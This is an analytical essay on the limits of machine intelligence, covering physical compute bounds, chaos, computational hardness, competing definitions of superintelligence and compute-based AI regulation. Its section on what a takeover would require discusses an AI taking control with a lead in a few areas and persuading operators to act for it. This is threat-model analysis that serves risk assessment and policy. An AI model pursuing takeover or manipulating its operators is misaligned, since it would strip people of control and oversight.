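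Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, claims that human brains come close to physical limits, but gives no figures. He may be right about some parts, since a single cell in the eye can respond to one photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Sharma estimates that the energy efficiency of the whole brain is about a million times below the thermodynamic limit. This overstates the gap, because a FLOP involves many smaller operations, but it still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Even a perfectly efficient brain would be limited by its size.

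This premise is therefore well supported, but progress could still stop near the human level for reasons unrelated to physics. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for "AI collectives and organizations". They are less sure about individual systems, partly because of what they call the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable, for example, that a modern AI model whose training data covered only the science known before Newton could work out general relativity.

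Machines don't always plateau at human level. The board-game program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and there is no similar automatic way to score a new theory of physics. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress could stall if people can't design good tests for abilities beyond their own. The recent mathematical proofs suggest that systems trained on human work can go beyond it, at least where a computer can check the answers.

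### How far compute can grow

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off at least a certain amount of heat each time it erases a bit. At 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The Sun's whole output would allow about 10^47 erasures per second.

Cooler computers can erase more bits per joule, but they have to be much larger to get rid of their heat. A shell around the Sun that runs at 300 kelvin and radiates all the Sun's energy from its outer surface would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Sun to Earth. At 30 kelvin, it could erase ten times as many bits, but each square metre would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the shell would have to be 100 times as wide. Light would take about two days to cross it.

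Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses nothing, because someone who knows the result can work out the original. An AND operation loses information because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that computers could in principle do everything with reversible operations, but would still have to erase information when they corrected errors.

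Lloyd also calculates how fast a computer could run if it used all the energy in its mass. The maximum rate is

operations per second = 2E ÷ (πħ),

where E is energy in joules and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. One kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules according to Einstein's E = mc², which gives about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The number of processors makes no difference, because dividing the energy among more of them makes each one slower.

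Nobody is likely to build this computer. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and even if it made only one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second by storing a bit on each atomic nucleus. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the matter would still give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power humanity uses. Nearly every operation would therefore have to be reversible.

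Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier derived a similar speed limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit in a region of a given size and energy, and comes to roughly 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere.

Gravity sets another limit, because too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. *Physical limits on information processing* shows that the maximum speed of a computer grows only with the cube root of its volume, so a machine with eight times the volume can be at most twice as fast. Returns to size therefore diminish, but this limit is far beyond anything people could build. To reach it, a machine one metre across would need more mass than 50 Earths.

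The physical limits leave room for compute to grow by many orders of magnitude, as the argument requires. They also mean that recent growth rates can't last. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 10^47 operations per second in about 60 years. Ordinary chips would need the Sun's entire output to run at that rate, even if they were as efficient as Landauer's limit allows. Growth therefore has to slow within a lifetime, although compute might still have increased by a factor of billions.

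### Faster minds have to be smaller

Light takes about 500 seconds to travel from the Sun to Earth, which would feel like 16 years to a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person. If two parts of such a mind were that far apart, sending a question and getting a reply would feel like 32 years. Each part would have to do most of its thinking alone, so a computer that large would probably work more like a society than like one mind.

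Lloyd measures how much a computer has to rely on separate parts by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one operation takes. For a shell 1,000 light-seconds across that performs a billion operations per second, the ratio is 10^12. In a human brain, the fastest nerve fibres can carry a signal across in about two milliseconds, roughly as long as a single neuron's pulse lasts, so the ratio is close to one.

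Light travels 600 kilometres in the time a signal takes to cross a brain. A machine that thought at a human pace could be that wide and still be about as closely connected as a brain. If it thought a million times as fast, it would have to fit within 60 centimetres to stay as closely connected.

This limits the size of a single fast mind, but not the total amount of thinking. A civilisation could build many small, fast minds or combine them into a larger and slower one. Whether its intelligence has plateaued might then depend on whether we count the whole civilisation as one system.

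### Tasks with a best possible score

Extra compute can't improve a performance that is already perfect, such as a careful player's at tic-tac-toe. Some tasks also have a maximum score below 100%. If two diseases cause identical symptoms and are equally common, no doctor or machine can correctly diagnose more than half of the patients from symptoms alone. A cleverer doctor might order a blood test, but any improvement would come from the extra information it provides.

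If the best humans were already close to the ceiling in most domains, no machine could greatly exceed them, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be impossible. It seems unlikely that humans are that close, because better tools and new ideas still regularly improve what experts can do. But they probably are close in some domains. A machine might be vastly better than people at designing proteins and only slightly better at editing a newspaper article.

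We often don't know how good performance at a task can get. Perfect chess has a definite result, but finding it would require an impossibly large search. As Genewein and colleagues point out, even a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, but this may hardly matter, since programs already play very strong chess with far less computation.

### Forecasting the weather

In the simplest kind of chaos, errors double at a steady rate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. Halving the errors in the initial measurements would then extend a forecast by five days. Making them ten times smaller would add about 17 days, and a thousand times smaller about 50. Better measurements would always extend the forecast, but each extra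 day would require them to be about 15% more accurate than the previous day required.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in small features such as gusts grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the previous one. For example, if successive tenfold improvements added four days, two days, one day and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days. This limit, the butterfly effect in its strict sense, would be a real plateau that no amount of computing could overcome.

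*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in conventional physics-based forecasting models. Very small initial errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Estimates of the resulting limit vary. One study cited by Vonich and Hakim found that measurements ten times as accurate as today's would allow useful forecasts about 15 days ahead outside the tropics. Others put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

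Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting conditions could extend weather forecasts much further. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather in 2020, compared the forecasts with what had happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the errors. On average, this cut the error at ten days by 86%. In the longest runs, forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

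No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% after four days. Some starting conditions can produce accurate month-long forecasts in GraphCast, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find them in advance.

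There is also reason to doubt that such models reproduce the atmosphere's limits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models on weather data and found that the models forecast well but don't show the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow as they do in physics-based models. The researchers think this is because the training data leave out small, fast changes, so the models learn how those changes usually affect larger weather patterns without tracking each one.

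They tested this explanation with four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of one to 24 hours. The 24-hour version forecast skilfully for 9.3 days. The one-hour version behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. The comparison isn't perfect, because running a model 24 times as often also gives its errors more chances to accumulate. But they found the same trade-off between realism and accuracy in a simpler simulated system, where they could control exactly what data the models received.

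Weather forecasting is therefore a plausible example of a plateau above human ability, though nobody knows exactly where it is. It also shows that estimates of limits can be very wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10^30 years of data, but AI models trained on about 40 years of data now rival the best physics-based models.

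Limits on prediction don't always limit what someone can achieve. A farmer who can't know whether it will rain in six weeks can still build a reservoir. A superintelligence might similarly do well in an unpredictable world by choosing plans that work across most possible outcomes.

### Problems that stay hard

Some problems may remain hard for any intelligence, however great. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term*, an essay from an investment firm, argues that we should discuss the limits of AI in terms of hardness, which computer scientists can define precisely. One of its examples is finding the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns to the start. Checking that a proposed route is below a given length is easy, but nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one quickly. Most experts believe no such method exists for this problem or thousands of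 others like it.

There are about 3 × 10^62 possible routes through 50 towns. If a computer powered by the whole Sun could check 10^47 routes per second, it would need about 100 million years to check them all. Yet ordinary software can find the shortest route in moments, because it rules out most routes without checking them individually. Exact methods can fail on much larger problems, but a delivery company usually saves very little by replacing a good route with the shortest one.

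Genewein and colleagues make the same point about hard problems in general. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while good approximations are often much easier to find. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do something useful, we would often need to prove that even a good approximation is too hard to find, and such proofs are much rarer.

Codes are a better example of a hard limit, because cryptographers design them so that an approximate answer is useless. Trying every 256-bit key at 10^47 keys per second would take more than 10^22 years, about a trillion times the Sun's lifetime. A clever machine might still steal the key or find a mistake in the software, but raw computing power wouldn't help.

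Even this depends on unproven assumptions about how hard some problems are to solve. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows with their size. If a refutation held up, those puzzles could still be very hard, though easier than many researchers had assumed.

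Pebblebed also claims that mathematics has no concept of intelligence that anyone could use to prove theorems. Legg and Hutter's score is such a concept, whatever its faults, and AIXI achieves the maximum score. But Pebblebed is right that some problems would constrain machines as well as people. That doesn't mean intelligence plateaus at the human level, since a machine could solve many more of these problems than we can before it got stuck.

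### Waiting for experiments

Some questions can't be answered by thinking about existing data. Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier than those who don't. The vitamin might improve their health, or healthy people might be more likely to take vitamins. Raye points out that a superintelligence couldn't distinguish some causes without an experiment, however much data it had. Other questions, such as what was said in a conversation that nobody recorded, can't be answered because the evidence no longer exists.

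Experiments also take time, and even a very fast mind may have to wait for a five-year drug trial. Such delays limit how fast knowledge can grow, but not necessarily how much can eventually be known. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually improve at the pace of laboratory science instead of the pace of computing. Progress would then look like a plateau to anyone expecting an explosion, although AI would still be improving.

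More compute probably yields more capability across many tasks until far above the human level, but the gains will end at different points in different domains. Individual designs can also reach limits. Genewein and colleagues say that giving today's models more computing time for an answer soon stops helping much, so further progress needs better models or many copies working together.

With these qualifications, the argument gives us good reason to doubt that intelligence must stop at the human level, but it doesn't rule out a higher plateau. Muehlhauser himself calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows, which would be a plateau.

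### Looking for a step in the scale

Even if intelligence keeps increasing, it might do so in steps. AI models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger, but Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some of these jumps come from how people score the tests. Suppose a model is tested on adding long numbers and gets credit only if all ten digits of the answer are correct. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it answers 11% of the questions correctly. With 90% accuracy per digit, it answers 35% correctly, and with 99% accuracy per digit, it answers 90% correctly. A gradual improvement in accuracy per digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the test score.

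The sudden rise can still matter to someone who uses the model for accounts and needs all ten digits to be correct. A user who needs only a rough total would not have noticed a jump. Here too, the purpose of a measure affects whether a threshold seems natural.

A better candidate for a real step might be the point at which AI can do AI research without human help. If machines can do 99% of the work almost instantly but people still have to do the remaining 1% at their usual pace, research can go at most 100 times as fast as before. If machines learn to do that last 1%, people no longer limit the pace and progress might suddenly accelerate, though the time needed for experiments would still limit it.

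This would be a step in the speed of progress rather than in intelligence, because the machines before and after it might have almost the same abilities. It also might not coincide with superintelligence. A machine could automate AI research but remain poor at medicine or diplomacy, or it could outperform people in virtually all domains but need human help with a few research tasks.

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, but they expect that real systems may progress unevenly on particular tasks. We therefore can't rule out that some important ability will appear suddenly, but nobody has yet identified a jump in ability that would mark a natural boundary for superintelligence.

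### Kardashev's types as plateaus

The Kardashev scale might seem to supply the missing boundaries, because the energy available from a planet's sunlight or a star's total output is limited. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a civilisation already using all the sunlight that reaches Earth would have to increase its energy use more than two-billion-fold to use everything the Sun produces.

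The planetary limit applies even to a civilisation with other sources of energy, such as nuclear fusion. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If people used fusion to produce another 10^16 watts, Sagan's figure for Type I, Earth would have to radiate about 8% more heat. This radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's temperature would rise by about 2%, or 5°C. A civilisation that stayed on its planet would then have a strong reason to stop increasing its energy use.

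A civilisation could plateau for centuries at the energy available on its planet if moving into space proved difficult. But it could also grow gradually from using a planet's energy to using a star's, by adding solar collectors one at a time. Once it used all of its star's output, it could double its energy by reaching a second star, long before it controlled a galaxy.

The figures show computing capacity rising only in proportion to power, which doesn't support Sharma's description of each Kardashev type as a "qualitatively different regime" for machine thought.

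A civilisation whose energy use had levelled off could also keep getting more intelligent, since better chips would let it do more computing with the same power. Once its chips reached their physical limits, its compute would level off too, but better algorithms might still let it do more with the same compute.

The Kardashev types therefore mark levels of energy supply rather than cognition. They could determine how long compute keeps growing, and so when some forms of intelligence stop improving. But they are unsuitable as thresholds for superintelligence, since the imaginary machine running on a town's power supply would be superintelligent while humanity was still far below Type I.

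## What the choice of definition changes for danger and for rules

Energy use is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine is, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may not be a good one either. Although some arguments about catastrophe assume a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, others assume only that it excels in a single dangerous field.

### One dangerous field

Sotos thinks savants, which far exceed humans in only one or a few domains, are a more urgent danger than superintelligence. Sotos distinguishes a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and speech. A mind can't hurt anyone without peripheral systems, and with powerful ones even an ordinary mind can do enormous harm. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because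 he controlled the security services.

Sotos argues that people with savant software can already misuse most of the weapons a hostile superintelligence might use. His main example is engineered disease. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos expects malicious people to create such a microbe first, because they can supply the money, staff and general competence themselves, so the software only has to be good at biology.

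He adds that superhuman biology software must exist before any superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in all domains. But Bostrom's definition requires only "virtually all" domains, and the superintelligence in Sotos's own diagram is weak in three, which could include biotechnology. A general system might also become superhuman at biology and most other things in the same year, with no long period in which only savants were dangerous.

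To compare the two dangers, Sotos imagines N people or machines that could each end civilisation, each with the same small chance P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the time until civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

median lifespan in years = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)).

This is close to 0.69 ÷ (N × P) when P is small. With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, the median lifespan is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

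A superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a biologist, so Sotos also tries a 5% chance per year, equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. He still wouldn't give superintelligence priority, because he expects at least that many people to have the ability sooner. But if only 3,000 biologists have it, adding the machine to his formula cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. If 180,000 people have it, the approximate number who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, the median falls only from 3.8 years to about 3.

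A superintelligence therefore adds little risk only if the risk from people is already enormous. The figure of 180,000 is probably much too high. If that many people had been able to end civilisation since 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until 2026. Sotos accepts that an attacker might need a fortune as well as knowledge. When he wrote, 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars, which would put civilisation's median survival time at 251 years.

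His argument gives good reason to think that a system far short of superintelligence could help someone cause a catastrophe, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant. He recommends making peripheral systems harder to misuse, which would also help against a superintelligence. Even a brilliant plan may require physical objects that take time to make. If the plan needed a transmitter every thousand feet across the world, people would have a chance to notice.

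### What a takeover would require

Taking control of the world is different from doing it great harm. A saboteur can black out a city by damaging the right substation, but keeping a city supplied takes engineers, managers and people who can deal with whatever breaks. Sotos observes that attackers in biology can choose any weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. A machine that seized power would become a defender and have to cover all its own weaknesses.

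An AI that killed everyone would have to run power stations and chip factories without human help, or it would soon stop working. A system that was superb at biology and poor at everything else couldn't run them. But a malicious person who used that system might not care what happened afterwards.

People who fear a takeover are therefore usually thinking of something much broader than a savant. Examples are Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligent AI, which no group of people can compete with, and an "overwhelming superintelligence" far smarter than all of humanity combined. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns that superintelligent systems could replace "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

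A machine could probably take over without outperforming all of humanity combined, because people would be unlikely to unite against it, and some might help it for money or by mistake. Human conquerors have taken over large empires without being much cleverer than their opponents at most things. They needed a large advantage in a few areas, such as warfare or winning followers, and enough competence in the rest. The same might be true of a machine. The size of the advantage it would need depends on how well people defend themselves, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which a takeover becomes possible.

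Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention autonomy, so a machine that only answered questions could be a superintelligence in his sense and still lack high autonomy, one of the three properties Aguirre warns against combining.

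Aguirre and Sotos disagree most about narrow tools. Aguirre considers their risks serious but governable, like those of other powerful technologies, while Sotos thinks narrow biological software may be the most dangerous software of all. They differ mainly because of the number of people governments would have to restrain. Governments have kept nuclear weapons under control for decades, but by Sotos's count only two individuals could start a global nuclear catastrophe. If software enabled thousands of people to start a pandemic, restraining them all would be much harder.

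### Four machines compared

The table applies the main definitions to four machines. One is superb at breaking into computer networks and poor at everything else. Another is a million copies of an AI, each as capable as a human expert and ten times as fast. The other two are the superhuman machine that runs on a town's power and the star-sized machine that only adds one and one.

| | Performance (Bostrom) | Organisation level (Genewein and colleagues) | Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Resources (Sharma's figures) | Could it threaten humanity? |
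|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-field system | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent, though it may beat a large team in its field | Probably very low | Perhaps part of one data centre | Yes, if someone uses it against essential services; unlikely to take over alone |
| A million expert-level copies | Perhaps superintelligent, if they count as one system | Fast enough, but may not do better work | Unknown; perhaps little higher than one copy's | 100 gigawatts; 10 million brain-equivalents | Yes, if they work together against people, because they could pursue many plans at once |
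| Superhuman machine on 20 megawatts | Superintelligent | Unclear, since it may not beat large teams | Probably high, but depends on the reference machine | 2,000 brain-equivalents | Yes, if it can control powerful systems or persuade people who do |
| Star-sized machine adding one and one | Not superintelligent | Not superintelligent | Very low on any ordinary reference machine | 3.8 × 10^22 brain-equivalents | Not by thinking, but it could cut off Earth's sunlight |

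None of the four measures matches the last column. The single-field system fails both performance tests and probably has a very low universal score, yet it could do great harm. The star-sized machine has by far the most resources but no useful intelligence.

For the first three machines, the danger depends on what they can reach and what they or their users are trying to do, and none of the definitions covers either. Cutting a machine off from the internet would reduce the danger, but Sotos counts words as a peripheral system too. A persuasive machine that could still talk to its operators might get one of them to do what it couldn't do itself.

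The star-sized machine could instead harm us by blocking sunlight. If its innermost shell were closer to the Sun than Earth is, almost no sunlight would reach us, whatever the machine was calculating. Watts are a poor measure of intelligence, but they are the right unit for judging how much machines might compete with people for energy.

### Superintelligence in declarations, bills and company plans

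A definition in a law or declaration also determines who has to do what. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

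"All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone together. A machine somewhat better than the best expert in every field might qualify in the first sense but not the second. People can sign a declaration without settling which meaning applies, but an inspector enforcing the ban would need to know. The ban wouldn't cover savants under either reading, so anyone persuaded by Sotos would want a further rule.

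The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower standard of performance. It requires an artificial superintelligence to match or exceed humans in most domains, which is closer to what many writers call AGI. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers systems that developers could easily modify to meet these conditions.

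These conditions resemble Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A machine that far outperformed every scientist but only answered questions would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense but might not be one under the bill. A moderately capable AI that could run a company for months and rewrite its own code might meet the bill's definition without meeting Bostrom's.

In its 2025 draft of an international agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, defines a superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Using danger as the threshold avoids arguments about whether poetry counts as a domain, but it also makes it true by definition that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. The dispute is then about whether someone could soon build one.

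Nobody could safely test whether a machine met MIRI's definition, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can check beforehand, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Companies have added adjectives to "superintelligence". In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. That November, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed "humanist superintelligence", which would always serve people, have limited autonomy and tend to focus on particular problems. One of his examples was a medical superintelligence.

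"Personal" and "humanist" describe what the AI is for and who should benefit, but not how capable it has to be. A system that greatly outperformed doctors only at medicine would be a savant in Sotos's terms. He would doubt that specialising in medicine makes a system safe. He points out that software that predicts a drug's harmful side effects contains knowledge that someone could use to cause those effects.

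### The American government's new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, the American government adopted a definition of superintelligence with no threshold. President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law.

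That law (CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*) defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-set objectives. A satnav recommends a route to a destination its driver chose, so it may well qualify as AI. Before the order, the satnav was a standard example of a machine too narrow to be superintelligent.

The order's stated reason is that today's most advanced systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, but its definition isn't limited to those systems. Trump also told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House has since applied the new term to America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about government services.

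The order has little legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, puts no obligations on private companies and carries no penalties. The order applies only to the executive branch, but Trump described it more broadly on 27 October, writing that his administration would soon ban the term "AI" in relevant documents "and everything else", as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) reports.

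A narrower definition may follow. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of advanced systems. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can change the statute. A new statutory definition could change which products existing AI laws cover. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that, more immediately, federal vocabulary may diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards.

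Until then, the two meanings are easy to confuse. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is expected to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the report finds super intelligence safe, that finding might be about chatbots and spam filters rather than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If lawmakers enacted the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence using the order's definition, they would prohibit ordinary software that the statement's signatories never meant to ban.

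On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't define super intelligence. The commitments apply instead to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", a common name for the most advanced AI models, and the extracts don't define that term either.

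Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Sotos worries about specific dangers like these, and a model could pose them without being a superintelligence. The companies also promise to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways, which is closer to the worry about losing control.

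The accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Arnold & Porter suggest that regulators might still act against a company that broke its public promises, and that courts or insurers might come to treat the commitments as the normal standard of care.

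### Why rules count training compute

Lawmakers often want to regulate dangerous capabilities but write rules about training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold for other reasons, such as their large number of users.

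Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before training begins, while capability tests need a trained model. For example, a developer can calculate in advance that 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training, would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Compute is also the same whoever measures it, while a capability score depends on which tasks the examiners choose. Aguirre adds that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce limits through the supply chain.

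As algorithms improve, training compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 10^24 in 2026 and 4 × 10^22 in 2029. A developer could then build an equally capable model while staying far below the European threshold of 10^25. Keeping training below MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24, rather than 10^25, would delay a given capability by only about two years, or by about 15 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms.

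Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then apply to more and more developers, including universities and small companies. Even at a fixed 10^25 operations, the European rule covers models far from the frontier, since the training run for xAI's Grok 4 used about 50 times that much compute.

Whether the compute threshold should move depends on which danger lawmakers have in mind. If a certain level of biological skill is enough to help someone start a pandemic, that level stays dangerous even after better models appear. The threshold should then fall as algorithms improve, because models will need less compute to reach that level. If the worry is that one system will outmanoeuvre everyone else, including people who use other AI systems to defend themselves, its lead over those systems matters more, and the threshold might reasonably rise as frontier models advance.

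Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays just below the European threshold whether it answers in a second or reasons for a day. If it has 40 billion active parameters, 100,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second for a year would use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than its training used. That would count as training compute only if the developer used the results to train a model.

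This matters most for the million expert-level copies in the table. A rule about training applies equally to one copy and a million, although the million are much more likely to be a threat. Aguirre proposes limiting the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, so that systems can't become too powerful or work too fast for people to oversee. The limit on running AI would be harder to enforce, because operators can spread copies across many data centres, while the largest training runs use many closely connected chips.

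A compute threshold can also miss savants. A specialised biology model may need far less training compute than a general-purpose one and still be more dangerous in its field. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, allowed for this by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations in general, but above only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A threshold can also miss a small model trained to imitate a large one, unless the rule counts some of the compute that went into the large one.

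Compute is better for deciding which developers to examine than for measuring danger. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses it this way, setting a threshold of 10^26 operations above which systems must go through a government testing programme. Regulators could then base restrictions on how a model performs in the tests, including when it has plenty of time to reason and when many copies work together. They would still need a separate way to find small, specialised models, perhaps by requiring anyone who trains an AI on dangerous biological data to report it, however little compute they use.
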